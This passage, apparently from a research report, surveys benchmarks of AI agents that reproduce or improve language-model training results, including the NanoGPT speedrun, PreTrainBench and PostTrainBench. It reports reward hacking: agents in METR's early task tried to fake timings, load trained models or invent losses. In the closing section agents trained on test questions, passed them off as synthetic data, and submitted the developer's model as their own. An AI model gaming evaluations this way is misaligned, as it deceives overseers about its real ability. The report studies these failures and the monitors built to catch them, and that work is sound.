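The result isn't a reproduction of GPT-3. OpenAI describes GPT-3's advance as learning a task from a few examples in its context (the text it receives), without further training. Training a model on one kind of problem doesn't show that it can do this, or that it knows as many facts or writes as well as GPT-3. The experiment also starts from GPT-2, so it belongs with post-training. It is still a very informative measure of how much more people can now get out of an old base model.

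RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* cites several sources for the claim that training models to reason with reinforcement learning only became workable with base models from about 2024, because earlier ones were not good enough. Zhang's experiment used GPT-2, which is five years older, but the newer model's examples may have given it the ability it lacked. If so, the result is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning needs a capable starting point, and it shows that such examples can make an older base model capable enough.

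Nobody could have repeated the experiment in 2021, and the reason matters for the ladder. Researchers may have had everything they needed except the knowledge that the method would work, or the method may only work on a model this small with examples that no model of the time could have written. Training GPT-2 on the solutions that people wrote for GSM8K in 2021, followed by the same reinforcement learning, would help show which is true. If the model also scored about 24%, knowing the method would have been enough. If it scored far lower, most of the original score depended on the newer model's text.

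An agent could easily do what Zhang did and write the examples itself. Its success would then depend partly on how good its model is at school mathematics, and a model that is better at mathematics could reproduce a later target without being better at research. On a ladder meant to measure research, evaluators should therefore forbid text from models newer than the target, including the agent's own model, or at least report results that use such text separately.

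### Ways to limit what the agent already knows

The most direct remedy for memorised recipes is to use a model whose training data ends before the target's release. Owen and Bye did this by choosing a very recent technique, but it is nearly impossible for old targets. Excluding GPT-3 would require training data from before May 2020, and no model from that time could sustain work as an agent. A new model could be trained only on old text, but it would have much less to learn from. Later knowledge could also get in, because pages with an old date often contain later edits, and the examples that teach the model to use tools would come from people who know about GPT-3 or models trained on text about it.

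New targets don't stay new for long, either. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests how well agents write papers, uses papers from 2025 conferences instead of the papers from around 2024 that PaperBench and similar benchmarks use. If recent Claude Opus models have training data up to December 2025, as the quiz on dated events suggests, that data may already include the 2025 papers too.

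Sealed environments, in which the agent works without a network, prevent downloads. ProgramBench is a strict example. According to SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, the agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write a program that behaves the same way. It can run the original to learn what to build, but it can't see the source code and may not decompile the program (turn it back into readable code). This setup wouldn't work as well for reproducing language models, because an agent that could question GPT-3 freely could use the answers as training data. A sealed environment also doesn't stop the agent from using what it remembers from its own training.

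Withholding material from publication can keep an agent from relying on memory, but only if the right material is withheld. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures the loss of its base models on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. Outsiders can't train on a test they have never seen, so a good score is unlikely to come from memorised answers. But the methods for getting a low loss are as public as before. To hide those too, a developer would have to choose a target model built with methods it had never described. Only the developer could then confirm that the target was fair, and publishing the details to convince everyone else would make the target unusable for later tests.

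An evaluator can also start every agent from the newest public recipe and ask for an improvement. METR began its speedrun experiment at record 78, from March 2026, and Bakouch describes a setup that rewards agents only if they beat the latest record. Remembering old records then helps very little, because the agent starts from the best of them. METR's results suggest that improvement is much harder than reproduction. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

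As with any open problem, though, a poor result may mean only that little improvement was possible. NanoGPT-Bench avoids this by measuring how much of five months of human progress on the speedrun an agent can recover. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 9.3% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). But an agent may have memorised answers unless its training data ends before those five months begin.

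There is a good argument for not restricting the agent's knowledge. Human researchers also start from public recipes, as the Marin and Covenant-72B teams did, and this doesn't count against their work. A company that used agents for research would give them every paper it could find. If the test is meant to measure what agents could do for such a company today, it would be odd to use an agent with no knowledge of the past six years.

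This defence covers knowledge of methods, but not copying the target's code or weights, for which a human researcher would get no credit either. It is also weaker when the ladder is used to warn about automated research, because people building the next model can look up everything except what is new in it, and an old target contains nothing new. So it makes sense to let agents use what they remember and the published papers, but to forbid the target's code, its weights and text from newer models.

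The evaluator can measure how much memory helps by comparing the agent's results on pairs of recipes that took people about the same effort to find, one from before the agent's training data ends and one from after. Speedrun records are suitable because reproducing them takes little compute. If an agent without access to the papers matched eight of ten older records but only two of ten newer ones, most of its success probably came from memory. If it matched about as many of each, the evaluator could put more trust in its results on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

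## Results from chains of training records on one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a series of closely spaced targets. Each is a training script for the same small model that reaches the same loss faster than the previous script. Several groups have tested agents on this contest or close variants of it, and their experiments are the best evidence so far of how agents perform on a dated sequence of past results.

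### How each record builds on the last

The rules of the speedrun's main track fix the text, the target loss (3.28) and the machine (eight H100s). Contestants may change almost everything else, including the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level GPU code. They normally start from the current record's script, so a late record contains most of the earlier useful changes.

A new record can be less than a second faster than the last, and two supposedly identical machines can differ by more than that on the same script, so contestants time the old script again on their own machine. In one case that METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the same script and 86.22 seconds to run the new one. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second improvement from the official time, which made the new record 85.58 seconds.

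The speedrun also has an optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants there may change only the optimizer, the initial parameters and a few related settings, such as the learning rate. Because time doesn't count, a method can win by doing far more calculation in each step. A 10% reduction in steps on this track is therefore not comparable to a 10% reduction in time on the main track.

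### Where people's progress came from

METR's analysis of April 2026 covers the main track's first 77 records, in which 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Together, the records that directly applied a known technique sped up training by a factor of 6.7, those that adapted an existing idea by 3.0, and those with a newly invented idea by 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, where successive speedups add up, about 55% of the progress came from directly applied techniques, a little under a third from adapted ideas and about 14% from inventions.

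Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. By then contestants had already borrowed most of the ideas that were easy to borrow. In July, METR had a language model estimate the work behind each record from its code and discussion. It estimated that a 1% speedup took about two hours with an imported idea and roughly eight times as long with an invented one. The estimate for imported ideas excludes the original work of inventing them.

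An agent that knows the research literature could therefore repeat the largest part of the 31-fold speedup without inventing anything. The later records are a better test of invention, but they offer less speedup.

The record history credits four of the 77 records to an AI agent together with a person. The agents were Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, all built specifically for research and optimization. Their changes included a faster kernel, better memory access and a different learning-rate schedule. Station also found that the compiled code ignored one of the script's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but many recent human records aren't deep either, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. It is unclear how much the human partners steered the agents.

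### Reproducing one record at a time

Researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh were the first to test agents systematically on this chain. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* covers the first 21 records. These give 20 steps from one record to the next, and the benchmark leaves out one that consisted only of a software upgrade. For each of the other 19, the agent receives the earlier script and has to reach the target loss as fast as the later one. Its score is the share of the human speedup that it recovers:

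share recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here t_old and t_new are the training times of the two human records, and t_agent is the time of the agent's script. If people cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent gets it down to nine, the agent has recovered 50% of the improvement. An unchanged script scores zero.

The agent may also receive hints: pseudocode for the changes, a prose description of them, or a summary written like a short research paper. The researchers tested four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with five ways of organising the search and six combinations of hints. They ran everything three times, for a total of 6,840 runs of about ten hours each.

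Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The best result was 46%, from o3-mini with all three hints. With pseudocode alone, o3-mini recovered 40% to 43%, depending on the search method, compared with 12% to 25% with the paper-like summary. So it could often carry out a change when given the steps, but was much worse at working them out from something like a paper. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to make the complicated changes and broke the script.

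Record 12, one of the hardest steps, achieved a 30% speedup by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing fast attention code. METR describes this as essentially a migration to an existing library, but R1 recovered only 9% of the speedup and o3-mini 10%. The models' training data may have ended before the tool came out, so the researchers gave them its documentation with examples. Their scores then fell slightly, to 7% and 6%.

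In a smaller experiment, o3-mini had all three hints but had to continue from its own earlier script instead of the human one. It recovered about 60% of the speedup on the first step, about 20% on the second (compared with about 60% when it started from the human script), and nothing on the third. This result is the most relevant to rebuilding whole models, because an agent that rebuilds a model from scratch always has to build on its own work. A good average on separate steps can therefore greatly overstate how far such an agent would get.

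All four models came out in early 2025, so their scores are now out of date. The later experiments give much stronger agents a different task, improving a recent script without any hints, so they don't show how the 46% has changed.

### Improving a recent script

The best two agents in METR's July experiment improved on record 78 by 1% to 1.5%, about what one or two human contributions achieve at this stage. GPT-5.5 timed each part of a training step, found that data loading was slow, and rewrote it for a gain of about 0.4%. The speedrun's maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. Most of Claude Opus 4.8's gain came from shortening the training schedule and giving more of it to the final stage, in which the model trains on longer passages.

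Much of the rest was adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants of the script, many of them combinations of the same few numbers. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two agents' ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as mostly fiddling with settings and less useful for other models.

METR also had to redesign the task because agents tried to cheat on early versions. In the final version, a protected program runs the timer, checks that the model is untrained at the start and calculates the loss from the model's predictions. Without these safeguards, an agent could report a false time, load a trained model or make up a loss.

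The company Intology ran a similar test, *NanoGPT-Bench*, over a longer stretch of the chain. According to Prime Intellect, each agent had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100s and no internet. The best agent recovered only 9.3% of the human progress. Agents used most of their compute to tune settings. Claude Code and an agent based on Karpathy's autoresearch considered changing the algorithm more often than Codex did, but still tended to avoid it.

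### Prime Intellect's two experiments

Prime Intellect has twice run agents on the optimizer track. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the May experiment, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could read the records and proposals people had published. Over two weeks, the agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200s (a newer version of the H100). Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, both better than the human record of 2,990.

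The agents depended heavily on other people's ideas. One of the most useful was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon. Opus found it in a public proposal, but only because the researchers had restarted the run. The researchers stepped in about 100 times, sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method. In one phase they allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

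For the second experiment, Prime Intellect removed the agents' internet access. It made 153 runs with 18 models in August, each on a machine with eight H200s. To claim a result, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds, and a locked program then checked the average loss against the company's stricter limit. A separate model checked the runs for cheating every hour and found none in hundreds of reports.

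The agents started from a script that needs 3,290 steps, and the best public result was 2,600. The score is the share of this gap that an agent closes. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, so its score is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
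| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Intellect's harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

These figures come from Prime Intellect's results page as of 23 August 2026, when five of the listed runs were unfinished. The page had no entry for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

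The 81.7% depends on two step counts that Prime Intellect obtained in different ways. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, and Prime Intellect's stricter test added 40. The 2,600 steps come from a submission that the leaderboard had not yet accepted and that Prime Intellect did not put through the stricter test. If that submission also needed 40 more steps, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap. The submission may also not be purely human work, since Prime Intellect had published its agents' scripts and notes in May for anyone to use.

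Differences of a few places in the ranking mean little. Two runs of the same model in the same harness typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, which is almost 8% of the gap. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point was 35 steps. The company also started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one, so the final results show what a model can do on a good attempt. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to explain in this way, although GPT-5.5's run was much shorter.

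GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how much it gained from others' work. It reached 2,950 steps in May but only 3,234 in August. It also had more time and human help in May, but its first run that month reached only 3,296 steps before the two agents exchanged notes. Most of its later progress in May therefore seems to have come from ideas that Opus or human contestants had found, and less from the extra time.

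Fable 5's result also gives an approximate lag. Its recipe clearly beat the human record of 2,990 steps from mid-May, and Prime Intellect published the result in August. The best agent was therefore at most about three months behind people on this track, measured to the date of the experiment rather than the model's release. This lag is very short, but it comes from a single selected run on a narrow task. Prime Intellect was surprised by how little was new. All the winning ingredients resembled published methods, and almost every model found the same ones.

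The best agents stood out in how they handled evidence. The company had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs they measured it themselves. Opus 5 retried a setting that had made no difference earlier, this time with a newer recipe, and got a new best result. Kimi K3 removed two components that had helped it before, because a later change had made them useless. Grok 4.5, by contrast, twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

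### Autoresearch on nanochat

Karpathy's autoresearch is a small setup in which an agent edits a training program, trains a model for a fixed time and tries to lower the loss. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) reports that when he let an agent work on nanochat this way, it tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a 24-layer model, and together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

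The 11% looks much better than METR's 1% to 1.5%, but nanochat had more left to improve. Contestants had improved the speedrun's script 77 times before METR's agents saw it, whereas nanochat's leaderboard was only weeks old and the record holder had just changed the dataset. The changes also worked on a model twice as deep, which is the stronger result because a laboratory that used agents for research would also try ideas on small models first.

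Latent Space and Prime Intellect both found that some agents wouldn't keep working. In March, according to Latent Space, GPT-5.4 failed to follow an instruction to loop forever, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked for more than 12 hours and ran 118 experiments. In May, Prime Intellect's Opus 4.7 agent repeatedly declared its work finished and was idle for about 22 hours of its first session, while GPT-5.5 almost never paused. An evaluator who lets an agent decide when to stop may measure its persistence more than its research ability.

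### Nine objectives instead of one

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested whether agents that do well on one objective also do well on others. They used Karpathy's autoresearch setup, where each experiment trains a small model on a single chip for up to ten minutes. The nine objectives are to reduce:

- the number of parameters
- the tokens, the training time or the number of optimizer updates needed to reach a fixed quality
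- the computation per token or the peak memory during training
- the memory per user, the time to generate text or the time to answer a long prompt when people use the model

The agent works on one objective at a time. Its model must stay below 1.05 bits per byte on held-out text, a limit slightly above the starting program's score, and must also stay within limits on other resources. For example, when the agent tries to make the model smaller, it may not use more computation per token or more memory than the starting program. The agent gets 100 experiments per search.

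Chen and colleagues compared six agent harnesses, each with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. With Opus 5, the best programs cut the number of parameters from 50.3 million to 13.2 million and the training time from 600 seconds to 210. No harness was best at everything. One of the simplest, which changes one program a step at a time and keeps whatever helps, came second overall with both models and beat several much more elaborate systems.

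AutoScientists, a harness that coordinates a team of agents, came first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra. Much of the difference may be due to how many experiments it ran, which averaged 85 with Opus 5 and only 30 with GPT-6 Astra. In the simple harness, Opus 5 did better than GPT-6 Astra on eight of the nine objectives. These comparisons are less reliable than Prime Intellect's because each program trained with only one seed, so an agent that tries 100 programs and keeps the best one that passes will sometimes keep one that passed by luck.

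Chen and colleagues also retrained some winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. One of these programs took 30 minutes to reach a quality that took the starting program almost 48 minutes, and it used 43% fewer tokens. After about 51 minutes, though, the starting program overtook it. The agent had set the learning rate to fall almost to zero within the first half hour, which suited a short run but limited the model's improvement in a longer one.

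In a further search, they gave an agent a collection of the earlier discoveries and asked for the best model it could train in an hour. The model reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for one of the same size trained with the starting program. The ideas were therefore more useful than the finished programs, at least once an agent had adapted them to the longer run. One idea was to apply a single block of the network eight times, with different strengths each time, instead of using eight separate blocks. Other researchers had recently published a similar method, as they had for many of the 32 findings the paper lists.

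The Arena has no human records, so it can't measure how far agents are behind people. Its results show that a score on one objective is weak evidence about the others. A conventional program that only adjusts settings was designed for Karpathy's original task of lowering the loss, but it came last across the nine objectives.

### What a chain of records leaves out

A chain of records makes a practical ladder. At $3 per H100-hour, one training run of the March 2026 record costs about 57 cents, so an evaluator can afford to repeat it many times. The steps are small enough for the evaluator to detect modest improvements in agents, whereas an agent could get much better without moving from reproducing GPT-2 to reproducing GPT-3. Each record has to be faster than the last, so the records are always in the same order by date and by performance.

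The low cost comes from leaving out data work, training at scale and post-training. Data work alone is a large omission, since Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data has contributed more to recent progress than better model recipes. The agents also always start with a working script, so they never have to get a first version running.

Some of what people learn on the small model carries over to larger ones. The Muon optimizer first appeared in a speedrun record, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it in models thousands of times larger. But METR warns that training a model this small is probably very different from what matters at 100 billion parameters or more. An agent could therefore come close to the newest speedrun record and still be unable to rebuild GPT-3. The reverse is unlikely, because an agent that can't improve a small training script with quick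 feedback would probably struggle even more with a large one.

### The attempts that failed

The speedrun's history contains only the ideas that worked. One of the two contributors METR interviewed spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and the only one that worked gave a 3.1% improvement. Another record took about 40 hours of reading and experiments, but METR's language-model judge estimated about seven hours because so little code had changed.

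METR asked contributors about six records in detail. They estimated that these records, which gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, took 142 hours in total, about 1.6 times the judge's estimate. METR therefore raised its estimate for the whole contest to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 of work. That is probably still too low, because it can't include the time of people who tried for weeks and never set a record, and it leaves out most of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas between attempts.

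The missing failures make human research look cheaper than it was, and the comparison with agents depends heavily on that cost. METR's main estimate is that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup, which puts the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 at $3,300. The horizon would be $120 if the true cost were $1,000, and $14,400 if it were $10,000. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is less sensitive to the assumption, but the two are so close that their order changes at the lowest assumed cost.

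For agents, the bias can go the other way. The four agent records on the main track appear in the history because they succeeded, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or what they cost. Karpathy's figure of about 20 useful changes in 700 is much more informative, as are the logs Prime Intellect published from its 10,000 runs in May. Evaluators can use logs like these to count an agent's failures exactly, which they can't do for its human competitors.

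## Results from agents that train complete models

In the speedrun experiments, agents always started from a working script and used text that somebody else had prepared. In other experiments from 2026, agents had the larger task of producing a finished base model or turning a base model into a useful one. Evaluators compared the results with what people had built.

### A base model in one day

PreTrainBench, which appeared in early December 2026, is the closest anyone has come to a ladder of whole base models. Each agent has to pre-train a language model in 24 hours on sixteen H100s, with open internet access. The evaluators test the model on 22 benchmarks, and each agent makes three runs. The table lists two agents' scores alongside those of models that people trained.

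| Model | Trained by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | People | 26.2 |
| Delphi, 3.4 billion | People | 28.8 |
| Olmicro, 275 million | People | 30.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's model | Agent | 34.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon's model | Agent | 35.6 |
| Olmicro, 450 million | People | 38.4 |
| Olmicro, 1.4 billion | People | 55.6 |

If reproducing a model means matching its average score, both agents can reproduce Pythia, Delphi and the smallest Olmicro model, but not the two larger Olmicro models. Delphi came out in 2026, so by this definition both agents would have a lag of less than a year. That figure greatly understates the lag. Marin built the Delphi suite to study how loss changes with scale, and its 3.4-billion-parameter model scores below an Olmicro model a twelfth of its size, so beating it shows very little about how close the agents are to the best models of 2026.

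The human developers also used more compute, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train the Pythia model. The agents' budget is about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which has to cover failed experiments as well as the final run. The agents beat Pythia with less than a quarter of its training compute, but they could use datasets and methods that nobody had in early 2023.

A difference in compute budgets could explain why the agents failed to match the Olmicro models. An agent that spent its whole day on one run could train a model with 450 million parameters on roughly 200 billion tokens. Developers often train small models on a trillion tokens or more, which for this size would take about five times the agents' budget. If the Olmicro team did that, even a perfect agent might not have matched its score, but if the team used less compute than the agents, the same scores would show a gap in skill. An evaluator could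 settle this by training a model with the Olmicro recipe on sixteen H100s for a day and adding its score to the table.

With three runs per agent, the 0.9-point difference between the two agents would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.4 points, which would be unusually low.

PreTrainBench also found that bits per byte, a measure of loss, predicted benchmark scores poorly. An agent that chooses its recipe by loss, the obvious thing to watch during a run of less than a day, may therefore choose the wrong one. The finding is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's proposal to track progress by pre-training loss. In the discussion of that proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

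Elie Bakouch, who presented Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments, objects that PreTrainBench may reward finding a recipe. An agent with internet access can look for the best public recipe and dataset for a small model and run them, so the agent that finds the better recipe could win without doing better research. The benchmark can still serve as a ladder, because the agent has to get the recipe working on sixteen chips and leave enough time to finish. But small differences between agents are harder to interpret, and an evaluator would need to read the logs to see whether an agent had compared several recipes or copied the first good one.

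### The same budget for people and agents

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided unequal budgets by training the human reference on the agents' hardware. One of its six tasks is pre-training. The agent gets four GB300s, a newer generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips, for 12 hours and has no internet access. It starts from nanoGPT, a basic training program, and about 8 million documents from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The tokenizer is fixed, but the agent chooses the model's size, architecture, optimizer and numerical precision.

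The score is perplexity, where lower is better, on 4,007 documents that the agent never sees. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with the OLMo 2 1B recipe for the same 12 hours on the same chips. They used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models. Inference costs in the table are for this task alone.

| Recipe or agent | Harness | Perplexity | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
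| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 12.77 | $44.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 12.89 | $41.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 13.33 | $5.07 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 13.60 | $21.29 |
| OLMo 2 1B recipe (human reference) | – | 14.17 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 14.43 | $12.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 14.81 | $5.41 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 16.31 | $8.59 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 16.76 | $1.92 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex | 17.58 | $0.54 |
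| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Code | 20.67 | $0.50 |
| MiniMax M3 | Codex | Failed | $0.44 |

Four of the eleven agents beat the human recipe. The top three trained slightly smaller models (1.15 to 1.44 billion parameters, compared with 1.48 billion) on fewer tokens (16.6 to 21.6 billion, compared with 31.4 billion). Their final runs therefore used at most about two-thirds as much compute as the reference run. This is partly because the agents had to do their development within the 12 hours, whereas people had developed the OLMo recipe beforehand.

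However, the OLMo recipe was a poor fit for the task. Its developers designed it for trillions of tokens of varied text, but OpenWebText has only about 9 billion, so the reference run went through the same text three or four times. The agents could adapt to the small dataset and the short run. Zhou and colleagues adapted the reference much less, trying two configurations, OLMo 2 1B and the larger Olmo 3 7B, and keeping the one that did better. An experienced engineer with 12 hours to tune the recipe might have done as well as the best agents, so that would be the obvious comparison for a future test.

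The agents reproduced only the efficiency of the OLMo 2 1B recipe, at one small scale. They beat a 12-hour imitation of the model, not the real one, which the Allen Institute trained on far more text. The OLMo 2 family first came out in November 2024, so if this recipe were a reproduction target, the best agents' lag would be at most about two years. Nobody knows whether they would also beat a recipe from 2026.

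Kimi K3 beat the reference in Claude Code but not in Codex, so whether it counted as reproducing the target would depend on the harness alone. Part of this difference may be luck, because no agent could have attempted all six tasks twice. One attempt at all six takes about 260 chip-hours, and Zhou and colleagues used around 350 per agent in total, including checks.

### A transformer from 2019 as the target

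Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, named after recursive self-improvement, compares agents with a published result instead. In its language-model training task, an agent without internet access has 24 hours and one H100 to improve a small GPT training program. The text comes from enwik9, a billion bytes of Wikipedia. The agent can use 800 million bytes for training and 100 million for development. The evaluators then run the submitted program three times from scratch, for 30 minutes each, and take the median BPB on the last 100 million bytes.

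The human reference is a transformer with 64 layers and 235 million parameters, which Al-Rfou and colleagues at Google published in 2019. It reached 0.85 BPB. Vals AI converts BPB into a score with three fixed points, so that the starting program scores 0, the reference 0.5 and an assumed theoretical best of 0.6 BPB scores 1. This formula reproduces its published scores:

score = (ln(1.3699 / x) / ln(1.3699 / 0.6))^k

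Here x is the BPB of the agent's model, 1.3699 is the BPB of the starting program, and k is about 1.26, the value that gives the 2019 transformer a score of exactly 0.5. For Claude Fable 5.2, whose model has 0.8232 BPB, the two logarithms are 0.509 and 0.826. Their ratio is 0.617, which gives a score of 0.54.

| Recipe or agent | BPB | Score | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8232 | 0.54 | $294 |
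| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8308 | 0.53 | $404 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.8427 | 0.51 | $245 |
| 2019 transformer (human reference) | 0.8500 | 0.50 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.8536 | 0.49 | $300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.8607 | 0.48 | $589 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.8978 | 0.43 | $80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8983 | 0.43 | $277 |
| Starting program | 1.3699 | 0 | – |

As of 15 October 2026, only three of the 27 listed agents had matched a seven-year-old result. Two of the agents that missed it, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, beat the much newer OLMo recipe in Singularity-Bench. The difference in compute probably explains this. Vals AI gives the 2019 model's training time as 175 hours on a TPU v2. If that means a standard board with four of these Google chips, the 2019 run had about 60 times as much compute available as a 30-minute run on an H100. An agent can therefore have a short lag on one ladder and a long one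 on another, depending on whether the evaluator limited the human recipe to the agent's compute budget or allowed the recipe's original budget.

Vals AI warns that the results are not a matched reproduction of the 2019 paper's training and testing. Each agent also had only one attempt, and Claude Fable 5.1 missed the reference by only 0.4%, so another attempt could easily have changed the outcome. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are listed with identical results and costs, which suggests that the 27 entries may not all be separate attempts.

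Fable 5.2's BPB is 3.2% below the reference. For comparison, Vals AI cites Transformer-XL, a 2019 design whose error on a similar Wikipedia text was about 9% lower than that of a strong recurrent network. An improvement of that size would score about 0.63 on the index. The index's milestone for a substantial advance is 0.6, or 0.789 BPB, and no agent has come close to it.

The best submissions relied on published methods. Most settled on transformers with about 85 million parameters and standard components from after 2019. Opus 5.5 added embeddings for patterns of several bytes and trained the model to predict one extra byte ahead, both ideas from earlier work. Running more experiments didn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 21st with 114 recorded trials, whereas Fable 5.1 finished fourth with 47.

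A score of 0.5 means something different on the index's other tasks. For judging web apps, it represents the level of agreement between two people, and for post-training, it represents the performance of another AI model, Muse Spark 1.2. An agent could therefore average 0.5 across all the tasks without matching human researchers on any of them.

### Post-training a base model

*PostTrainBench* gives agents ten hours to improve a small base model on one test. They can use the internet but have to write their own training code and find their own data. The benchmark uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests, which cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for a program). Each agent works on all 28 combinations.

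In the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of 23.2%. That was below the 27.9% scored by the best agent on record and less than half the 51.1% scored by the developers' own versions. Agents were improving quickly at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, scored 17.1%.

The base models averaged 7.5% without any training, but base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. When the researchers added a few worked examples to the prompt and left out the usual chat formatting, the untrained models' average rose to 18.1%. Most of the gap between 7.5% and the best agents' scores could therefore come from teaching the models how to answer.

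Function calling had a large influence on the ranking. The average gives each test a weight in inverse proportion to the gap between the official and the untrained models:

wᵢ ∝ 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

This formula gives function calling about 7% of the weight, but Opus 4.6 raised the models' average on it from 1.5% to 75.9%, which contributed 5.7 of its 23.2 points. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on training agents to do post-training, lists the six tests in a later version of the benchmark, which leaves out function calling. The published weights are the ones the same formula gives for those six tests. Applying them to the March results changes the order.

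| Agent or reference | Seven tests | Six tests, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Official models | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Untrained models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 19.4% |

On these six tests, no agent from March did better than giving the untrained model a few examples. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable, and putting them in one series would show a drop in performance caused by removing one test.

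Agents beat some official models on individual tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also got 91% with SmolLM3, compared with 84% for the official version. A third win, 33% against 31% on graduate-level science questions, is small enough to be chance. The agent could train for a single test, whereas Google's team had to produce a model that was good at many things. An evaluator who required one new model to match the official one on all seven tests would have counted none of these wins as a reproduction.

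Nearly all the agents used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. Only Claude agents added reinforcement learning, mostly on tests with answers that a program can check. Many agents stopped after two or three hours. Scores also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but 7.7%, barely more than the untrained models, in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

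### How agents cheated

The researchers used a language model to check each run for cheating and assigned the untrained model's score to any run it flagged. In the later and larger part of the evaluation, this check produced 23 flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, was flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Most of the violations involved the test questions. Some agents trained directly on them, and others copied them into their own training data and described them as synthetic examples. Less obviously, some agents wrote training examples to fit the test questions their model got wrong. One agent used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test. Other violations involved the submitted model. For example, after several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model instead of its own.

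In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged early on that it must not use a paid OpenAI model to write training data, but it did so about four and a half hours later. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. Such a violation invalidates the result even if it isn't deliberate.

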